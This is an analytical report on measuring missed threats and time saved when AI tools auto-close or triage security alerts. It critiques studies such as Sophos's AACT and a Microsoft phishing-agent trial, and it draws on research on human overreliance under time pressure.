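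In the example, the analyst upholds 175.5 flags a day, and follow-up investigations confirm 76.5 threats. If the records contain nothing else, the team appears to have caught every threat. If a supervisor then has all 585 flags investigated, the team finds the 13.5 threats that the analyst rejected, and the measured miss rate rises to 15% (13.5 of 90). The team will find the remaining ten threats only if someone searches the 9,415 closed items. Recorded misses may therefore fall only because people are checking less.

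### Auditing closed items

The most direct way to estimate missed threats is a random audit. Evaluators draw a random sample of closed items, investigate each one thoroughly and scale up the number of threats they find. Unlike an artificial test, an audit covers threats that actually arrived. Its weakness is that threats are rare among closed items, so a small sample may contain none.

Compare 300 known threats with 300 closed items. If a team's miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n threats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

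upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A team that catches 300 out of 300 threats very probably misses fewer than about 1% of threats of that kind.

An audit of 300 closed items in the example finds 0.3 threats on average, and 73% of such audits find none. When an audit finds none, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of *closed items* that are threats. But 1% of 9,415 items is 94 threats, more than the 90 that the AI flagged, so finding no threats in 300 items is compatible with an AI that misses half of all threats.

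To find ten threats on average, the auditors would have to check 9,415 closed items, which would take 157 hours even at the analyst's 60 seconds each. The estimate would still be rough, because a count of ten is compatible with a true average between 5 and 18, and so with an AI miss rate between about 5% and 17%. If the auditors checked 1% of the closed items each day, the audit would take 100 days, and the AI or the threats may have changed by then.

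Auditors can find more missed threats by sampling more heavily from the items that the AI came closest to flagging. If half of the missed threats were among the 5% of closed items with the highest scores, 300 items from that group would contain about three threats, instead of the 0.3 expected in a random sample of all closed items. Auditors then have to weight each result by the number of closed items it represents. They also have to keep sampling low-scoring items, because some threats may have received very low scores.

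Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor as accurate as the unaided analyst, with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, would flag eight of the ten threats among the day's closed items, along with 940 harmless ones. Evaluators who counted every flagged item as a miss would overestimate the AI's misses almost a hundredfold. Each flagged item therefore needs a full investigation before it counts as a miss.

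### What AACT's 1.36% stands for

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the tool that the security firm Sophos uses to close alerts for the organisations it monitors. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, based mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and for all customers. It closes the alert if the predicted probability is below a threshold. Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

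The 1.36% comes from an audit in which AACT sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, and they triage them as usual. The sample is stratified so that every category of alert has an equal share. Calculating an overall rate from this sample requires weighting each category by its share of the closed alerts. Otherwise, rare categories count for too much. Turcotte and colleagues do not say whether they did this weighting.

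The paper also does not state what the live rate is divided by. In its offline tests, the false negative rate is a true miss rate. On one public dataset, for example, the hit rate is 90.97% and the false negative rate is 9.03%, which add up to 100%. But a sample of closed alerts directly gives only the share of them that analysts would have investigated. Converting that share into a miss rate takes a further step, which the paper does not describe.

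Other figures in the paper allow a rough comparison. In a six-month dataset of 1,202,868 alerts, AACT closed 728,834 and analysts added 161,886 to investigations.

| If the 1.36% is a share of ... | Wrongly closed alerts | Miss rate | Share of closed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| alerts worth investigating | about 2,200 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| closed alerts | about 9,900 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The miss rate is about four times as high if the 1.36% is a share of closed alerts. Turcotte and colleagues add that the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, but without the number of customers, we can't use this to tell whether the 1.36% is a share of closed alerts.

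The evaluation treated the analysts' triage decisions as correct. If an analyst would have closed a real threat too, AACT's closure counts as correct, and if an analyst would have needlessly investigated a harmless alert, closing it counts as a miss. The 1.36% is therefore a rate of disagreement with analysts. It also leaves out one of the two sources of misses in the example, analysts wrongly rejecting a flag, because the evaluation always counts their decisions as correct.

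In one respect, the miss rate overstates how many attacks were missed. A single attack usually raises several alerts, and in all but two cases, other alerts from the same security event reached the analysts. Both exceptions happened because AACT had learned from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. People reported these two events afterwards, but the tally cannot include an attack that nobody ever noticed.

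In the offline tests, with a threshold of 50%, the model missed 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. This rate depends on the threshold, so other users of the method should not expect the same one.

### Second reviews and later discovery

Having a second person review the same items, without knowing the first person's verdicts, helps in two ways. The second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, and the overlap between the two allows an estimate of what both missed. Suppose two analysts each catch 80 of the 100 threats, and 64 of these are the same. If their errors are independent, the total is

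80 × 80 / 64 = 100

so an evaluator who knows only the three counts can work out that each analyst missed 20. Ecologists count animals in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate fails if both analysts find the same threats difficult. With an overlap of 75 instead of 64, the formula gives a total of 85, and each analyst's miss rate appears to be 6% instead of 20%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment on rare targets in which two searchers together missed no fewer targets than the better one did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones.

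A person and an AI may be less likely than two people to miss the same threats. In the security inspections with 33,819 images, the human inspectors and the detection model both caught 7,448 of the 8,627 images that the expert judged should be rejected. The formula gives an estimated true total of about 8,665, so both would have wrongly cleared about 38 images, although the tally lists none. If the inspectors and the model tend to miss the same images, the number is higher.

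Some missed threats become known later, when they do damage or when someone outside the team reports them. Breast screening programmes count cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, as the MASAI trial of AI-supported screening did. Later discovery can reveal attacks that never raised an alert, which an audit of closed alerts would not find. But it is slow, and it gives only a minimum, because an intruder who copies files and leaves unnoticed is never counted.

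### Seeding known threats

Seeding gets around the rarity of threats, because the evaluators know that every seeded item is a threat. With 300 seeded threats, they could estimate the invented team's 23.5% miss rate to within about five percentage points. The method suits any work in which people judge a stream of items, including approval requests from an AI agent.

Evaluators have to add the seeded threats to the stream before the AI sorts it. If they put the threats straight into the analyst's queue of flags, they measure only the confirm rate. In the example, they would find a miss rate of about 15%, which leaves out the threats that the AI clears.

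Airports have long experience with seeding. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined whether seeding results are good enough to assess individual screeners. They had data on 333 screeners of cabin bags over seven months, with one projected threat per 50 bags, and on 74 screeners of hold baggage over 16 months, with one test image per 30 bags. If the hit rate measures a stable ability, screeners who do well on even-numbered days should also do well on odd-numbered days.

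For cabin bags, the correlation between the two was only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven. For hold baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations. Most cabin screeners caught nearly all the projected items, so their scores differed little. The software also placed each item at random in whatever bag came along, which made some images much harder than others by chance. The hold baggage images were fixed combinations of bag and bomb at different levels of difficulty. Seeding with easy threats therefore produces a low miss rate that gives little information about how screeners differ.

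Hofer and Schwaninger point out in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that a hit rate also needs to be read alongside a false alarm rate. In the cabin bag data, individual screeners' alarm rates on bags without a projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%. These rates were not a clean measure of false alarms, because when a screener found a real weapon, the system recorded it as an alarm without a projected threat, just as it would a mistake.

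### Rare threats and the side effects of seeding

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Chen and Howe cite an experiment with simulated baggage that found four times as many misses when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Real threats can be rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the base rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

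Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with targets in 40–60% of trials and searches with targets in 1–30%. The decision criterion shifted strongly (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), while d′ did not change reliably (g = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). When targets were rare, people mostly became more cautious about reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects and are quicker to answer that there is no target.

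The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. One exception to the effect is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which reports that rare lesions were missed no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

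Auto-closing changes how often each person encounters threats. In the example, one in 100 arriving items is a threat. Among the flags the analyst reviews, the rate is one in six or seven, which should make the analyst readier to call a threat. Among the closed items an auditor checks, it is about one in 940. People miss the largest share of threats when threats are rare, so evaluators would do well to mix seeded threats into the audit sample, both to keep auditors alert and to measure how many threats they miss.

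Seeding counteracts the effect, mostly by making people more willing to report a threat. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that earlier researchers tried seven changes to the task, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets. These bursts also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a scheme in which only one person first read each image and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

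In Chen and Howe's first experiment, where participants searched for a letter, hits and false alarms probably rose, but the evidence for a higher d′ was weak, with odds of about 3 to 1. Participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to report that there was no target, up from 13.5. A second experiment, with shapes more like tumours, also found more hits and false alarms but no convincing gain in d′, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Seeding may still be worthwhile where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

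The seeded items also have to resemble the threats that matter. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, tools that appeared often helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A security team that seeds only fake phishing emails probably won't make its analysts more alert to stolen passwords.

In the pooled experiments, telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift towards "no target", perhaps because most of the messages confirmed that there was nothing to find. Airport systems show a message after a projected threat, whether the screener caught or missed it, and when a screener raises an alarm and no threat was projected. In cabin screening, screeners get no message after correctly passing a harmless bag, so the laboratory result may not apply there.

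A miss rate from seeded items is valid only for work that includes the seeding. If the invented team's work were seeded at the rate used in cabin screening, one per 50 items, the team would receive 200 seeded threats a day, and the share of threats among the analyst's flags would rise from 15% to 35%. If the organisation seeded for a month to measure its miss rate and then stopped, the analysts would probably become less willing to call an item a threat, and the true miss rate would rise above the measured one.

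## What counts as time saved

An AI can save time by making each review faster or by reducing the number of reviews. In the invented example, auto-closing reduces only the number of reviews. The analyst still takes 60 seconds per item but reviews 585 items a day instead of 10,000, so total daily review time falls from 166.7 hours to 9.75. Measuring only the time per item would show no saving.

| Measure | Analyst alone | Team with auto-closing | Saving |
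|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item (review time / items reviewed) | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 0% |
| Time per queue (all reviews of the day's items) | 166.7 hours | 9.75 hours | 94% |
| Time per threat found (review time / hits) | 125 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 94% |
| Total workload (reviews, follow-up, audits, rework) | 523 hours | 73 hours | 86% |

The last row also assumes that following up an item the analyst calls a threat takes 20 minutes, that auditors check 300 closed items a day at 60 seconds each, and that there is no rework. Working alone, the analyst calls 1,070 items threats, which creates 357 hours of follow-up, 330 of them spent on false alarms. The team upholds 175.5 flags, which creates 58.5 hours of follow-up. The percentage of time saved is lower than for reviews alone, but the team saves almost three times as many hours (450 instead of 157) because most of the work was following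 up false alarms.

Time per threat found can improve while detection gets much worse. If the AI flagged only the five most obvious threats, the analyst would need about a minute per threat found, and the other 95 would get through. This measure is therefore useful only when reported with a miss rate.

All four measures also depend on what the analysts did before. If they used to review only 3,000 of the 10,000 items before their shifts ended, they spent 50 hours on reviews, and auto-closing saves them about 40 hours rather than 157. The percentage of time saved can also differ from the percentage of alerts removed. Sophos's AACT cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, but if the closed alerts were the quickest to judge, it saved less than 61% of the time.

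### A randomised trial with phishing emails

Microsoft sells an AI agent that examines emails employees report as possible phishing and closes the ones it judges harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, measured how the agent affects analysts' speed and accuracy.

The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company. Each of them sorted 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious, using screenshots, the email's text, a list of its links and cleaned attachments. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

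- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and read nothing about AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's flags and 95% of its clearances were correct.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but without any mention of AI.

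Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for points by their percentile for speed, and paid from $35 for finishing in good faith to $85 for placing in the top tenth. Under this scoring, calling an email malicious earns more points on average than calling it harmless once the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%. That may be one reason why the control group wrongly labelled as malicious about 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared.

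The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict on certain emails and attaching an explanation that fitted the new verdict. In each queue, the agent flagged five emails, one of them harmless, and cleared 20, one of them malicious. Its hit rate and positive predictive value were therefore both 80%, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

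### Threats found per minute

The trial's main measure is the number of threats found per minute of analyst time. For the control group, it is

base rate × hit rate / average time per email

and for the aware group, assuming that they review only flagged emails, it is

positive predictive value × confirm rate / average time per flagged email

The productivity gain is the second result divided by the first. Bono calculated it for two levels of agent accuracy and two base rates.

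| Agent | Malicious emails | Threats found per minute, relative to controls | Share of the gain from hiding cleared emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | about 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% hit rate, 80% positive predictive value | about 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| No errors | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% hit rate, 80% positive predictive value | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The paper's headline figure is 6.5, and it describes the last row as the pessimistic case. But Microsoft measured the agent at close to 80%, and about 12% of the sampled emails were malicious, so 5.0 is probably the most realistic of the four figures. A perfect record on 11 malicious emails is weak evidence of a perfect agent, because by the formula used earlier for audits, it is compatible with missing up to 24% of threats.

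Every analyst in the trial reviewed all 25 emails. Bono then simulated hiding the cleared emails by combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. Doing the same for the blind group showed that about four fifths of the gain came from hiding emails and the rest from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

When analysts reviewed the whole queue, the agent saved little or no time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes and the control group 56.9, an 11% difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email and 24% less on each harmless one, although only the increase was statistically significant. Reading only the five flagged emails would have taken the aware group about 15 minutes.

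The paper labels these times as seconds per email, which cannot be right. The aware group averaged 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one, which comes to 50 for five malicious and 20 harmless emails, so the figures must be minutes per email and minutes per queue. The mistake does not affect the percentages. However, with the rounded averages, the formula gives a gain of nearly eight times instead of 6.5, perhaps because it uses times for flagged emails only.

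More seriously, the formula omits the agent's hit rate. An agent that misses half of all threats scores as well as one that misses none, if their flags are equally reliable and analysts handle them the same way. For the invented team, the formula gives 16 times as many threats per minute as for the analyst alone, even though the team catches fewer threats.

### The cost in missed threats

With an error-free agent, the aware group's hit rate was 88%, compared with 79% for the control group. Positive predictive value rose from 42% to 100%. The paper's "77% improvement in verdict accuracy" refers to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates. But the 100% follows from the design, because analysts who see only emails flagged by an error-free agent cannot raise a false alarm.

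With the 80% agent, the aware group's hit rate was 70%, nine points below the control group's. This matches the product of the two rates, since 80% × 88% is about 70%. To match the control group, analysts would have had to confirm 99% of the agent's true flags.

After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the difference at four points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial cannot support that conclusion. One of its research questions was whether the hit rate would stay within about three points of the rate for manual work. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8, so the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss five times that margin. Even if the true difference were zero, narrowing the interval to three points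 either way would require about 15 times as many analysts.

The adjustment is also hard to follow. Analysts with less than a year's experience had hit rates 8–9 points higher than others, and the aware group had fewer of them (11 of 56) than the control group (16 of 52). That imbalance explains about one point of the gap, but the adjustment shrinks it by five. In another table, the control group caught 82% of the threats that the agent flagged and 83% of those it wrongly cleared. This implies an overall hit rate of about 82% rather than 79%, which would widen the gap.

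Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared. The control group, which judged the same kind of emails without advice, missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason to hide cleared emails, because analysts tend to agree with the agent about them. But the analysts who saw the verdicts still caught 54% of these threats, and they would have caught none if the emails had been hidden.

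The aware group spent about 36 minutes on the 20 cleared emails and found half a threat on average, which is more than an hour for each extra threat. In the five flagged emails, it found 3.5 threats at about four minutes per threat. An organisation may reasonably decide that finding one more phishing email is not worth an hour of an analyst's time, but it would be accepting a higher miss rate to save that time.

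Bono also reports that analysts did not accept the agent's flags without checking them. The aware group upheld 54% of the false flags, and the control group called 48% of the same kind of emails malicious, but again the difference was not significant. The extra time the aware group spent on malicious emails suggests that they were investigating. But the planted errors were ordinary emails with the wrong verdict attached. The agent's real errors are probably on emails that are also harder for people, so analysts may catch fewer of them.

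The results exclude 13 responses with less than 40% correct answers: four from the control group, three from the aware group and six from the blind group. Bono states that excluding them did not change the results qualitatively. The exclusions are also unlikely to explain a fivefold gain, because the control and aware groups lost similar numbers of responses.

### Faster investigations of single alerts

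The phishing trial found no reliable reduction in the time spent on a whole queue, but an AI may save more time when a single alert requires a long investigation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working with and without Dropzone AI's investigation tool on two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. The alliance is an industry association, and Dropzone is a corporate member that supported the project. The alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content, although the press release presents the report as the work of both organisations.

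The alliance randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the tool. Those with the tool finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. These figures measure time saved per alert, on alerts that someone had already escalated. They don't measure how much time a team would save on a full queue, where most alerts never need a long investigation.

Published accounts differ on accuracy. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives 97% with the tool and 68% without it for the first alert, and 85% and 63% for the second, which are gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. The press release lists these gains in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% without the tool, which reduces the gains to 11 and 4 points. All of these figures point to faster work without a loss of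 accuracy, but the size of any accuracy gain is uncertain.

The alliance also scored how many of seven expected steps each investigation covered. From the first alert to the second, the score fell by 29% without the tool and by 16% with it. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, but the two alerts were different tasks, and the second may have been harder to document.

### Timing real tickets

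Simulations leave out the interruptions of real work and the local knowledge it requires. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, presented in February 2026, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed work on real alerts at a university SOC. They had built an AI companion that searches logs and threat databases, helps identify the device and user involved, and drafts a report for the analyst to check. Two of the researchers, who worked at the SOC as entry-level analysts, handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the AI.

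| Order | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 63.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 56% |
| With AI first (four tickets) | 41.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes | 4% |
| All eight tickets | 105.1 minutes | 67.7 minutes | 36% |

The paper reports a saving of about 40%, slightly more than these totals give. The order of the attempts made a large difference because whoever handles a ticket for the second time already knows what to look for. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. Those attempts took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the AI, a saving of 37%, but there were only four of each, on different tickets. The researchers also acknowledge that building the tool themselves biases the result.

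Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) then let the SOC's own analysts use the companion. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, they report on 108 tickets that six analysts handled with it between late April and July 2026. Three of the analysts closed enough tickets for a comparison between the time they took and their own estimates of the time needed by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with AI | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
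|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | about half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour for new kinds of ticket | about 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones | 10 minutes per ticket |

From these figures, Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30–50%. The times with the AI run from loading a ticket to closing it, including any interruptions, so they overstate how long the work took. The times by hand are estimates from memory, and analysts chose which tickets to give to the AI. We cannot establish any saving for A5 from the measured times without knowing how many of the tickets were routine.

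Medians are also a poor measure of total workload. The researchers sensibly used them to keep tickets that stayed open for days from distorting the results. But a few difficult tickets can take up a large share of a team's hours, and the median would hardly change if the AI made those take longer.

Checking the AI's work can use up the time it saves. At first, the companion reported its search results as text. Analysts did not trust the text, and one of them repeated every search by hand. In about four weeks, the analysts used the companion on only three tickets. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have invented and analysts could check at a glance. In the last four weeks, analysts used the companion on almost half of the SOC's tickets.

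Analysts did some extra work, writing ten of the 108 reports from scratch, restarting 14 tickets in a new session and filling in missing evidence by hand on 12. They may also have spent some of the time they saved on better work, since A2 said that the companion left more time to go into depth on a ticket. If so, time per ticket understates the benefit, and a manager who cuts staff in line with the estimated saving would lose that extra depth.

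### Resolution times and reopened incidents

Records from many organisations provide larger samples but have other problems. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used data from live operations to study what happened after organisations adopted a generative AI tool from Microsoft. In the third month, the average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower than expected without the tool. This result was only just significant (p = 0.0487), and the differences in the first two months were not significant. If the tool had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 14%.

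That study measured the time from when someone first opened an incident to when it was resolved, so the figure includes any waiting and is not a count of hours worked. It also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to close. Bono and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, caution that organisations that adopt the tool may differ from others in ways the data do not show, so the study cannot establish that the tool caused the difference.

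The time saved can also depend on the kind of alert. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts warning that confidential data might be leaving an organisation. Adopting the AI tool was associated with an 18% shorter time to classify these alerts, but only for true positives handled in the web portal. There was no effect for false positives. Where most alerts are false, such a saving is small overall. In the invented day's work, the 100 real threats take 100 minutes to review, so an 18% saving on them would be 18 minutes out of 166.7 hours.

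The same study used reopened incidents as a measure of rework. Incidents were 68% less likely to be reopened after adoption of the tool, but without the researchers' filtering of the data, the difference was 19% and not statistically significant. Microsoft's marketing material presents both the 18% and the 68% as effects of its tool, although the researchers warn that their study cannot establish causes. Like other routine records of misses, the reopening rate can also fall because people are checking less.

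## Why saving time can raise the miss rate, and when it does not

An AI saves time by removing work, and some of that work would have found threats. Misses can arise in four ways:

- The AI closes a threat that nobody looks at.
- Analysts still look at every item, but more quickly, and so rely more on the AI's verdict.
- Analysts still check the items that the AI has cleared, but less carefully than they would without its verdict.
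- The team acts only when the AI and the analyst both call an item a threat, so the analyst's wrong rejections come on top of the AI's.

In the invented example, 10 of the day's 23.5 misses are threats closed without the analyst seeing them, and the other 13.5 are true flags that the analyst rejects. Haste and reduced scrutiny cause none of these misses, because the example assumes that the analyst spends the usual 60 seconds on each flag and never sees a cleared item. A real team may have all four problems at once, and giving analysts more time per item does not help them catch threats they never see.

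### Threats closed unseen, and the price of looking

A threat that nobody looks at will be missed. Evaluators have to measure how many such threats there are, which depends on how readily the AI clears items. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which an AI ruled out mammograms before a radiologist saw them. At a cautious setting, it removed 17% of the work and 1% of the examinations that showed cancer.

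Analysts could catch some of the missed threats by checking the cleared items too, but each one would take much longer to find. Suppose the invented team checks all 9,415 cleared items at 50 seconds each, which takes 130.8 hours. If the analysts catch 30% of the ten threats there and raise false alarms on 2% of the harmless items, they find three more threats and raise 188 false alarms. That is about 44 hours of review per threat, compared with 7.6 minutes among the flagged items. Following up the false alarms at 20 minutes each raises the total to about 65 hours per threat.

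With these checks, the saving in review time falls from 94% to 16%. The team catches 79.5 threats, almost exactly as many as the analyst caught alone, and raises 287 false alarms instead of 990.

The 30% is an assumption, and it is low for an analyst who catches 80% of threats unaided. But the threats that the AI misses may also be hard for people, and people may look less carefully at items the AI has cleared. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed far more of the threats it had wrongly cleared than the control group did, which supports the idea that people look less carefully. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. He treats this as a signal rather than an established effect because the evidence comes from single studies or from designs open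 to other explanations.

People sometimes keep checking carefully after a machine has cleared an item. The airport screeners described earlier found at least 60% of the bombs that their explosives detector had missed. But people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, and threats were far more common in both of these experiments than among the example's cleared items, where only one in about 940 is a threat. Even with a catch rate of 60%, checking all the cleared items would take about 22 hours for each threat found.

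### Less time on each item

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on haste, in which members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

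In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could take longer. An answer scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an acceptable one, and the AI alone averaged 0.70.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Time per puzzle | Average score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 seconds | 0.66 | |
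| None | Yes | 44 seconds | 0.51 | |
| Advice shown at once | No | 76 seconds | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown at once | Yes | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 79 seconds | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |

"Poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine. When people saw the AI's advice immediately, the timer raised the share of poor advice they followed from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Their average score fell by only 0.03, which could be chance, while people without AI lost 0.15. Following the AI is a reasonable shortcut when it is usually right, so the advice prevented most of the harm from rushing. But relying on it also made the AI's mistakes more likely to go uncorrected.

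In threat analysis, rushing can therefore increase misses even when the share of correct decisions stays stable. If analysts who rush accept more of the AI's clearances, that share may hardly change, because nearly all clearances are correct, but the analysts will miss more of the threats that the AI has cleared.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no such effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. They followed poor advice 56% of the time with it and 51% without it, a difference that was not significant. People who had worked with the timer tended to keep up the faster pace after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. If analysts do the same, they will not immediately return to careful work once a backlog is cleared. However, the participants were laypeople solving puzzles with all the information they needed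 on the screen.

No exact replication has followed. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used the same puzzles but put everyone under time pressure, so its experiments cannot show the effect of time pressure. It found that two test questions with deliberately wrong advice were enough to predict, with over 90% accuracy, who would rely on the AI too much. In the main 2024 experiment, people who relied on the AI too much scored 70% on hard puzzles under time pressure if they had to give their own answer first, compared with 55% otherwise. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a team could reserve this slower procedure for the people and items that need it.

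The closest later test, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

| | Without time pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
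| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after bad advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

In this experiment, an answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain DNA test. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. They did not accept bad advice more often, but when they did accept it, their errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a change in how often they accepted bad advice.

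In the same data, the AI reduced the experts' average error, but when experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. Average error alone can therefore be misleading. Some of these changes may not have been due to the AI, because people often give a different estimate the second time, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

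*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also describes people who were more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's when they had more time. If people must answer before they see the AI's advice, a short deadline may leave them too little time to take it in.

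Slower work does not guarantee more independent judgment either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often. Requiring a minimum time per item may therefore prevent fewer misses than asking for the analyst's own verdict before showing the AI's.

### When both must say "threat"

Under auto-closing, the AI must flag a threat and an analyst must then confirm it before anyone acts on it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models this second step, and in its model, having people review every flag makes detection worse. The result comes from a simulation with invented settings and no real alerts or analysts.

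In the model, three detectors watch for attacks, and the system sends an alert if any of them raises an alarm. Together, they catch 98.4% of attacks and raise false alarms on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a random share of the alerts and uphold 90% of those for real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. The system automatically acts on every alert they do not review.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | False alarms acted on |
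|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

The drop in detection from 0.971 to 0.885 follows directly from the formula

detection = detectors' hit rate × [share reviewed × confirm rate + (1 − share reviewed)]

With full review, this is 98.4% × 90%, or 88.5%, which follows the same product rule as the invented example. The simulation therefore illustrates the rule but is not separate evidence for it.

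At the model's 2% base rate, 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Moving from 12% review to full review would add about 17 missed attacks but prevent nearly 1,170 unnecessary responses. Before counting the analysts' time, full review would be worthwhile unless a missed attack did at least 68 times as much harm as an unnecessary response.

Whether saving time raises the miss rate depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. If they sat in a queue, as they do in many security operations centres, reviewing 12% of alerts would detect only about 11% of attacks, and more review would always help. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the automatic response working every time.

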